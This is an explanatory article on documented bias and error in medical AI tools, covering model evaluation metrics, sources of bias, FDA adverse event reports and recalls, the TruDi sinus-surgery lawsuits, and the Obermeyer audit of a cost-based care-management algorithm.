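# Bias and Error in Medical AI: Documented Cases and Their Causes

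## What counts as a biased or erroneous medical AI tool?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a probability of sepsis, a mark on a mammogram, or a draft answer to a clinical question. Most of the tools with a well-documented record of failure are prediction models, which estimate how likely a person is to have a condition now or develop it later. Developers build them with machine learning, meaning that the software derives its own rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these tools have made errors that affected many patients at once. One widely used American program, for example, ranked patients for extra care by how much they were likely to cost, which is a poor guide to how ill they were.

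### How developers build a prediction model

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes an imaginary researcher who wants software that detects heart attacks. She starts with a hospital's records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, or features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. It also contains a label, the recorded outcome that the software has to predict, which here is whether and when the patient had a heart attack. During training, the software adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

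The model learns which features predict the label without using any knowledge of the heart. If patients with a high level of some enzyme usually have the label, the model gives weight to the enzyme. It also gives weight to a particular room if patients there usually have the label because nurses send suspected heart attacks to that room. The room is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Models that read images work the same way, but their inputs are pixels.

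Labels need as much scrutiny as features. A hospital database records heart attacks only as diagnoses, which a doctor made and somebody entered. The diagnosis is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and judging how good a proxy it is takes knowledge of the disease, clinical practice and how medical records are written. Interpreting gaps in the inputs takes the same knowledge. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) gives the example of a model that ranks emergency patients for beds partly on their history of heart failure. A patient whose diagnosis is in another hospital's system looks the same in the data as a patient who never had heart failure, and so gets a lower score.

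The finished model returns a score, usually a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the software raises an alert or reports a diagnosis. That choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Specialists often recommend more extensive surgery when the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that a cancer patient needed. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%, so two hospitals could use the same model and legitimately flag different patients.

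Developers test a model on patients whose records they kept out of training. If those patients come from the same hospital and years as the training data, the test measures only how well the model performs on similar people. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from places or times not included in the training data. ADNEX, for example, was developed with data from 5,909 people enrolled between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women enrolled between 2015 and 2019. Deployment means using a tool in the care of real patients, and it may happen with or without prior external validation.

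### What the performance figures mean

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to detect an illness that 50 of its 1,000 patients have. The tool's sensitivity, the share of people with the illness whom it flags, is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of people without the illness whom it does not flag, is 90%, so it correctly leaves 855 of the other 950 patients unflagged and raises false alerts for 95.

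| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A nurse who answers all 135 alerts will find 40 ill patients. The share of flagged patients who have the condition, here about 30%, is called the positive predictive value. It is low even though the tool flags 80% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of the others, because patients without the illness outnumber those with it by nineteen to one. A 10% false alert rate among the 950 patients without the illness produces 95 false alerts, more than twice the 40 correct ones.

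By the same arithmetic, positive predictive value changes with how common the illness is. If the tool keeps the same sensitivity and specificity in a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three alerts are correct. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it raises 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% are correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the table is correct for 895 of 1,000 patients, or 89.5%, while a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 950.

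Sensitivity and specificity are measured at a single threshold. Lowering it makes the tool catch more patients who have the condition but also flag more who do not. AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. In the invented hospital, 50 patients have the condition and 950 do not, which makes 47,500 possible pairs. An AUC of 0.85 means the patient with the condition has the higher score in about 40,400 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

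AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman could then reach the 10% threshold. The division would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the condition. In the invented hospital, the predicted probabilities should add up to roughly 50. If they add up to 25, the model understates risk by half on average, whatever its AUC.

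A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, as ADNEX was in the 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, yet Van Calster and colleagues counted 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. The damage was limited. At the 10% threshold the model still flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, along with 164 benign tumours, and at thresholds from 5% to 40% it led to better decisions, by the study's measure of benefit, than giving extensive surgery to everyone or to no one. Statisticians can correct miscalibration by refitting the scores to the observed outcomes, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but they often don't check for it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit, even when they claim external validation.

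### Error and bias

An error is an output that is wrong for a given patient. The invented tool makes 105 errors, missing 10 illnesses and raising 95 false alerts. Bias is systematic error in one direction, often against an identifiable group of patients. If 25 of the 50 ill patients are women and the tool misses five women and five men, it makes errors but shows no bias between the sexes. If it instead misses ten women and no men, its sensitivity is 60% for women and 100% for men, but the table above stays the same. The difference appears only when results are counted by subgroup, a part of the patient population defined, for example, by sex, skin tone or disease subtype.

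By these definitions, a biased tool always makes errors, but a test may not detect them. Suppose the doctors who wrote the heart-attack model's training records often overlooked heart attacks in women. A model that reproduced every recorded diagnosis would make no errors when tested against those records, but it would miss the same heart attacks the doctors missed. Predicted probabilities can also hide bias. If a tool gives an 8% risk to a group of patients whose real risk is 12%, no single prediction can be shown to be wrong, since each patient either falls ill or does not. The underestimate appears only when the predictions are compared with the share of the whole group that falls ill.

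Official and academic definitions differ on whether bias requires error. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", in all of the intended patients or in a subset. A tool that overstates every patient's risk is therefore biased under this definition, even if it affects all groups equally. The definition is still provisional because the document is a January 2025 draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists completing it among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

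Cross and colleagues instead define bias by its results, as anything that drives an algorithm to produce "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes". Under that definition, a tool can be biased even if its predictions are entirely correct. A model might accurately predict that patients from a poor district will do worse after a transplant, and a hospital might move them down the waiting list because of this. Whether that is unfair depends on what the hospital owes those patients, which can't be determined from a test set. The narrower definition of bias, as error that consistently runs in one direction, has a practical advantage because an outsider with the data can check for it.

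### Where the faults come from

The usual explanation for this kind of failure is that the data were biased. Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework largely because they found that explanation too vague to act on. They give an example of two models that seem to have the same fault but need different fixes. A researcher notices that her model misses more heart attacks in women, adds records from more women, and gets better results. A colleague notices that his hiring tool gives women lower scores and also adds data on more women, but sees no change. His model was trained on ratings by human assessors, and the added ratings reflected the same prejudice.

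Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of bias, which can overlap. Their earlier draft, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), listed six and did not yet include learning bias. The first medical example below is invented. The others draw on both versions and on *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019).

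- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust. People in a district with few clinics die sooner after a stroke, and a model that has learned this rates them as poor candidates for rehabilitation.
- Representation bias: the training data contain too few of some patients. Pregnant people may make up only 5% of a dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, so the model has little to learn from about them.
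- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. Prescriptions for painkillers stand in for pain, although doctors do not treat everyone's pain alike.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones. The same underlying condition can present and progress differently in men and women.
- Learning bias: choices in training widen the gap between the cases a model handles well and the rest. Training that rewards only overall accuracy can yield a skin-lesion model that is right about the many harmless lesions and occasionally misses a cancer.
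- Evaluation bias: the test data do not represent the patients on whom clinicians will use the tool. The developers of one eye-scan system found that it worked on images from one machine and failed on another's, which a test on the first machine alone would have concealed.
- Deployment bias: people use the tool for a problem other than the one it was built to solve. A model that learned from lesions serious enough for a biopsy may do worse at screening the general public.

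The list does not name leakage, which occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Leakage usually makes test scores unrealistically high. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* describes a deliberate example, in which a model predicting which children had leg pain was given a variable that recorded where the pain was. One of the variable's values was "no pain", so it revealed the answer. The AUC rose to exactly 1.000, above the ceiling of about 0.96 that the researchers considered defensible.

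### Four facts that distinguish one case from another

The evidence on real failures is usually not detailed enough to distinguish all seven sources, but most failures can be sorted by where the problem entered: the label, the data, the evaluation or the use. Measurement bias in the outcome is a label problem. Historical, representation, aggregation and learning bias mostly produce a model that works better for some of the patients in its data than for others, so they count as data problems, as do shortcuts. Leakage is an evaluation problem when its main effect is to inflate a test result. The point of entry determines the remedy and bears on responsibility. For example, a hospital that uses a tool on the wrong patients has made a different mistake from a developer who chose the wrong label.

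The consequences of a fault depend on whether clinicians used the tool on patients or researchers only studied it. A shortcut in an unreleased model misleads the readers of a paper, but if a hospital is using the model, it can misdirect treatment the same day. There is also less evidence about deployed tools. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a tool in daily use at the Mount Sinai hospitals, notes that only a few studies had assessed models after deployment.

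It also matters who found the fault. A developer who reports a problem before release has shown that at least one check works, whereas a discovery by outside researchers after years of use suggests that earlier checks were missing or too weak. But outside researchers may lack access to the model's workings, or may test it with a threshold or a definition of the illness that the developer never intended, so the developer's reply should appear with the finding.

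Harm to patients is the hardest of the four to establish. A wrong output does damage only if somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it. In the invented hospital, a doctor may notice some of the ten missed patients anyway, and a false alert may waste a few minutes or lead to a course of needless antibiotics. The performance figures don't show which of these happened. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) also showed that a model can keep strong discrimination (a high AUC) or good calibration after deployment and still leave patients worse off. Challen and colleagues describe how this might happen in cancer care. A model predicts that certain patients will do badly, so their doctors offer palliative treatment where they might have tried for a cure, and the patients' deaths then make the prediction look correct.

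## Where are failures recorded, and what do the records miss?

Harm from a medical AI tool becomes public only when somebody notices and records it. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals may have to report individual events to the FDA, and a manufacturer that finds a fault in its product may recall it. Some injured patients sue, and journalists search the reports and court files. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions, groups such accounts into numbered incidents. Academic researchers usually start with a tool, before anyone has complained of an injury. In an audit, they use the records of many patients to compare the tool's outputs with what happened to them.

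### Reports to the FDA

American rules require manufacturers, importers and health facilities to report when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They generally have 30 days to report, or five if the public is in substantial danger. Patients and clinicians can also file reports but don't have to. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists this reporting among the general controls on all devices, so the same rules apply to those that use AI.

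For decades the reports went into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace its separate databases. MAUDE was due to be replaced in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. The launch does not change what companies have to submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The weaknesses of the reports therefore carry over to the new system.

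MAUDE had no reliable marker for machine learning, so counting AI failures meant compiling a list of AI devices and searching for each by name or approval number. A search of this kind found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 25 devices whose approval documents or marketing confirm that they use machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports. Forty-three reports (16%) described harm to a patient, including two deaths, and another 175 described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

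Problems with data input account for 218 of the 266 reports, or 82%. Most of these involved machines that failed to take a picture, not bad medical records or unrepresentative training data. In 203 cases the device captured no data at all, typically because a scanner arm moved on its own, a part broke or a scan stopped halfway. In the other 15 it captured defective data, such as an image with a portion cut off. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, or 69%. The machine uses machine learning, but the three cases in which a scanner arm struck a patient were mechanical faults. More than half of the 43 harms were extra X-rays, mostly from repeated scans.

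Errors by the algorithm itself account for 25 reports, about 9%. They include wrong heart rates, higher-than-expected insulin doses, and a contraceptive app that mispredicted ovulation. Excluding the mammography machine leaves 82 reports, of which the algorithm's share could be at most about 30%.

Reports of problems with how people used the devices are rarer than reports of device faults, but they more often involve harm. Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 use reports and 33 of the 248 fault reports, making it about four times as likely in use reports (ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In five of the 18, a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, as its label states, and the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. One of the five users had a completely blocked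 coronary artery and delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. The ratio is based on only 18 use reports, though, and people have little reason to report a mistake that did no harm, which would make use problems look more dangerous than they are.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, covered a longer period and used a different list of devices. They found 943 reports for 2010 to 2023 and state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of them. Their own breakdown by FDA product category doesn't support that figure, since the four largest categories hold 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still heavily concentrated, with 319 for a bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes, mostly for misidentification, and 275 for a DarioHealth home glucose meter.

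Glucose meters do not appear among the 266 reports because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. The typical failure in the same database is either a stuck mammography machine or a misidentified bacterium, depending on which devices count as AI. A large number of reports also does not show that a product is bad. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers of the two products may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people use a device.

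The forms are also often incomplete. The location of the event is missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. For devices of all kinds, the date is missing from 22% and the occupation from 13%. According to the paper's text, it is unknown whether the reporter was a health professional in 73% of the AI reports, but the paper's counts work out to 65%. The information that was filled in can be misleading. Both events filed as deaths concern Dario meter users whose relatives gave no indication that the device was involved. In another case, a heart-scan analysis missed a patient's disease and the company filed the event as an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst.

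The total also depends on how reports are matched to devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, matched them by approval number and found 489 reports, on 36 of the 691 devices they studied. This method probably misses some reports, because few carry an approval number. Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of these, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming.

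Even when a report blames the algorithm, the manufacturer may dispute it, and an outsider who has only the report cannot tell who is right. Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event and that no patient came to harm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain each one fully. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, had mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

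### Recalls

The FDA defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. Companies usually start recalls voluntarily and often fix the device in place with a software update. Because a company has to give a reason for a recall, recalls are somewhat better evidence of a fault than individual reports.

Several research teams have matched recalls to the FDA's list of AI devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues did so in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*), and Lin and colleagues included recalls in the study described above. Ren, Zheng and colleagues looked at how soon after authorization recalls came (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Chen, Teng and colleagues focused on the causes of recalls (*Regulatory Insights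 From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, 2025).

| Study | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 |

The studies' recall totals differ mostly because each team counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so a single fault with several recall numbers counted more than once. Ren and colleagues counted each device at most once, recording only whether and when a company had recalled it. Lin and colleagues left out everything cleared after July 2023, and Chen and colleagues left out devices that had not come through the FDA's most common route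 to market. A few products also account for many of the recalls. One device has 27 of the 113 recalls in Lin and colleagues' list. The share of AI devices with at least one recall varies less between studies, at about one in twenty.

The most common route to market is 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. They suspected that the process misses early failures, and checked whether companies had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test of the device's performance on patients or their data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6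 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies.

The raw difference is just as clear in Ren and colleagues' data. Companies recalled 2.6% of devices that had a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents didn't settle the question. But they also recalled 12.1% of products combining software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. When the team's statistical model adjusted for this and other characteristics, the effect of missing study information shrank. The estimated recall rate for devices without a study was 1.39 times the rate for devices with one, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes the possibility of no difference. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within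 a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without, with widely overlapping intervals.

Missing validation is associated with recalls in both studies, but it is uncertain how much of the association is due to the missing validation itself. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but did not separate software from machinery. Neither study can show that a clinical test would have prevented a particular recall.

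Companies seldom gave poor predictions as the reason for a recall. Chen and colleagues attribute 42% of AI-device recalls to software design, compared with 7% for other 510(k) devices. Another 23% of the AI-device recalls were still under investigation. The software faults in Lin and colleagues' examples tend to be problems such as flipped images, lost scans, a display that shows the wrong patient, and radiation applied to the wrong place. For one of the 40 devices, the example is low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. None of the examples mentions a tool that worked worse for one group of patients than for another.

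Recalls, safety notices and reports often cover different devices. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries, and found 25 AI devices with a European notice but no matching report in MAUDE. Of the 43 devices recalled in the United States, 22 had neither, so a hospital that checked both sources before buying would have found no sign of trouble with them. Some of these gaps may be matching failures, because the search relied on company and product names.

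### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The best-known recent allegations of physical injury involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. The company says the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

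Before the change, Reuters found, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. By November 2025 the reports described injuries to at least 10 people, and most alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

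Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, whom Acclarent had paid as a consultant, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify either suit's allegations.

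Acclarent denies the allegations and told the courts that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were continuing when Reuters published its account.

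Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the increase can't show what caused the injuries. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a report may lack the details needed to identify a cause. Reuters' figures also don't include the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi much more after 2021, reports would have risen even with unchanged software. TruDi also located instruments before machine learning was added, so an instrument can appear in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to the new features.

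Recall records give some such reasons. In November 2021, Acclarent recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of an FDA entry. The company listed damage to the carotid artery among the possible consequences. In September 2023, it told customers to stop using certain scraping instruments with one version of the software because the screen could show the tip in the wrong place. This recall affected 141 units, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the change involved the machine learning. Neither recall establishes whether these faults contributed to either stroke.

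In October 2025 Integra recalled 1,198 adapters because some combinations of parts might not meet the system's accuracy specification, according to another FDA entry, RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). Ralph's case is also Incident 1436 in the public AI Incident Database, whose *Erin Ralph* page gives both the allegation and the companies' denials. An entry there makes a case easier to find but adds no evidence about its cause. The plaintiffs' law firm Morgan & Morgan is now seeking clients through a web page, *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*. More claims may follow, but a rise after such advertising would be weak evidence that the device had become more dangerous.

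The lawsuits could uncover more than the reports, since the parties have exchanged evidence that outsiders can't see. Some of it, including the surgeon's records, is under a protective order. If the cases settle, the public may never learn what the evidence showed.

### Why biased predictions rarely lead to a report

TruDi's alleged errors involved particular patients on particular days, but a biased prediction usually doesn't produce such an event. The FDA's reports are about single patients, and no single patient's case can show that a tool's probabilities are too high or too low for a whole group. Babic and colleagues therefore expect miscalibrated tools to escape the reporting system.

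Bias against a subgroup is even harder to notice, because only a comparison between groups reveals it. A doctor sees one patient at a time and may accept a wrong score without question. A patient whom a program ranks too low for extra care may not know that a program was involved, or that a similar patient from another group ranked higher, so neither the doctor nor the patient has an event to report.

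The legal definitions also make some failures hard to report. A tool that performs slightly worse for women than for men may be running as its maker designed it, which leaves no malfunction to report. The form's only categories are malfunction, injury and death, so it has no place for a tool whose accuracy has declined because the patients have changed. Babic and colleagues note that doctors who find a tool unhelpful and ignore it probably won't report that. Software that ranks patients for a support programme may not count as a medical device, in which case these reporting duties do not apply. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt its reporting system to bias, drift and false output from AI devices, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

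Documents from before a product's release rarely show whether it was tested for bias. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public decision summaries for their 691 devices and found no assessment of bias for 631 of them, or 91%. Seventeen summaries gave results by race or ethnicity, and one gave them by skin tone. Only 24% reported the device's sensitivity. The share of devices with some assessment of bias rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19% of those cleared from 2021 onwards. A company may have run tests that its summary leaves out, but the doctors who use the device can't check them.

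This is why most of the known cases of bias come from researchers' audits. For example, researchers found the racial gap in the program that ranked patients by expected cost by comparing its scores with patients' actual health across a large hospital population. Such an audit needs a hospital that keeps the scores, can link them to later outcomes and will let researchers publish the result. Large teaching hospitals are most likely to meet these conditions, so the documented cases overrepresent the tools they use. A tool used in small clinics with no research staff could be just as biased, but nobody would have the data to find out.

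## What happens when a tool is trained to predict the wrong thing?

A model can accurately predict what its developers trained it to predict and still misjudge patients, because the training label may be a poor proxy for what clinicians want to know. Ordinary testing rarely exposes this fault because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they used in training.

The best-documented case is a program that ranked patients for extra care by their expected cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

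### The program that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the tool they studied, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product.

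The audit used 2013 to 2015 data from a large academic hospital that ran the tool on its own primary-care patients. The tool took in the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th, it sent their doctors some background information and asked them to consider enrolment.

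The score predicted what a patient's care would cost in the coming year. The maker had sensible reasons for choosing cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and insurers already have accurate spending records, whereas no single number in a medical record measures health. The rest of the industry also predicted cost, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they did so. But using cost to stand for need assumes that equally ill people receive equally expensive care.

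To check that assumption, Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients to their medical records and compared people with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts could mislead if doctors recorded diagnoses differently for the two groups, but laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia at equal scores. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

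The count of conditions may understate the gap, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording a diagnosis, and Black patients in the sample made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients.

The program's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. Those with the same score went on to cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include transport, competing demands from jobs and children, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system, though they can't tell from their data how much each contributes. Black patients also had higher costs for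 emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery.

### Two equally ill patients

In an invented example, Ann and Beth have equally advanced diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Ann lives near a clinic and sees a kidney specialist every three months. Beth works hourly shifts, lives two bus rides away and misses half her appointments. Clare has diabetes and high blood pressure but healthy kidneys, and she never misses a check-up. A cost model predicts all three women's bills to the dollar.

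| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1 |
| Clare | 2 | $9,000 | $9,000 | 2 |
| Beth | 3 | $7,000 | $7,000 | 3 |

If the programme has two places, Ann and Clare get them. Beth is as sick as Ann and sicker than Clare, and she might gain most from a nurse who could arrange her appointments. But comparing the tool's predictions with the patients' actual bills would show no error.

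Improving the model's accuracy can't help Beth, since its predictions are already perfect. Leaving race out of the inputs can't help either, because the disadvantage comes in through the spending that the model is trained to predict. Her score will rise if her kidney disease puts her in hospital and raises her bills, but by then it is too late for the programme to prevent the admission.

### What changing the label did

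Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap with a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped was equally ill. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the simulation doesn't show that. Its figures cover the patients the tool put forward automatically, about 3% of the total. Only 1.3% actually enrolled, and 19.2% of those were Black. The simulation also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sicker White patient below the cutoff never replaced anyone, and it used patients' actual illnesses, which a working tool would have to predict. The 46.5% is best read as a measure of how far the tool's ranking differed from a ranking by illness, not as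 a forecast of what a better program would achieve.

A separate experiment comes closer to such a forecast. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same method and inputs, changing only the label. They then ran each model on patients they had kept out of training and looked at the 3% it ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
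|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The 14.1% Black share of the top group comes from the researchers' own cost model, so it differs from the commercial program's 17.7%. Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled that share. The illness model's top group also had about 40% more of the hospital's chronic illness than the cost model's and about a quarter less of its spending. A hospital that wants only to find its most expensive patients would still choose the cost model.

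Doctors had a say in who enrolled and could have corrected the ranking, but they changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment at each score had ignored race, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients in its national dataset. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the rest of the method the same, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration to use a better label in a later version of the product.

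Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells the tool, called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but the criticism was that accurate predictions of cost gave a biased ranking of need. In October 2019 two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

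### Why more data can make a flawed label worse

When a model performs badly, developers often add more information about each person. This usually helps when the label is good, and it rarely does harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that it can do harm when the label is a proxy.

One example comes from criminal justice, where courts use models that predict arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is also probably less likely to offend again, but the same policing makes a new arrest more likely. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input therefore raises this person's score, which makes it better at predicting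 arrests and worse at predicting crime.

The general result takes a few symbols. Suppose a model already uses some inputs and a developer adds another. Let V be the amount by which the new input moves the predictions apart among people who otherwise look alike (its variance). Let C be the covariance between those movements and the true outcome, which is positive if the predictions tend to move towards the truth. The change in average squared error on the true outcome is then:

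change in error = V − 2C

V can't be negative. If the label is the truth, or differs from it only by random noise, C equals V and the new input reduces the error. If the new input changes predictions in a way that is unrelated or opposed to the truth, C is zero or negative and the error grows. Between these cases, the input helps only if C is more than half of V. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

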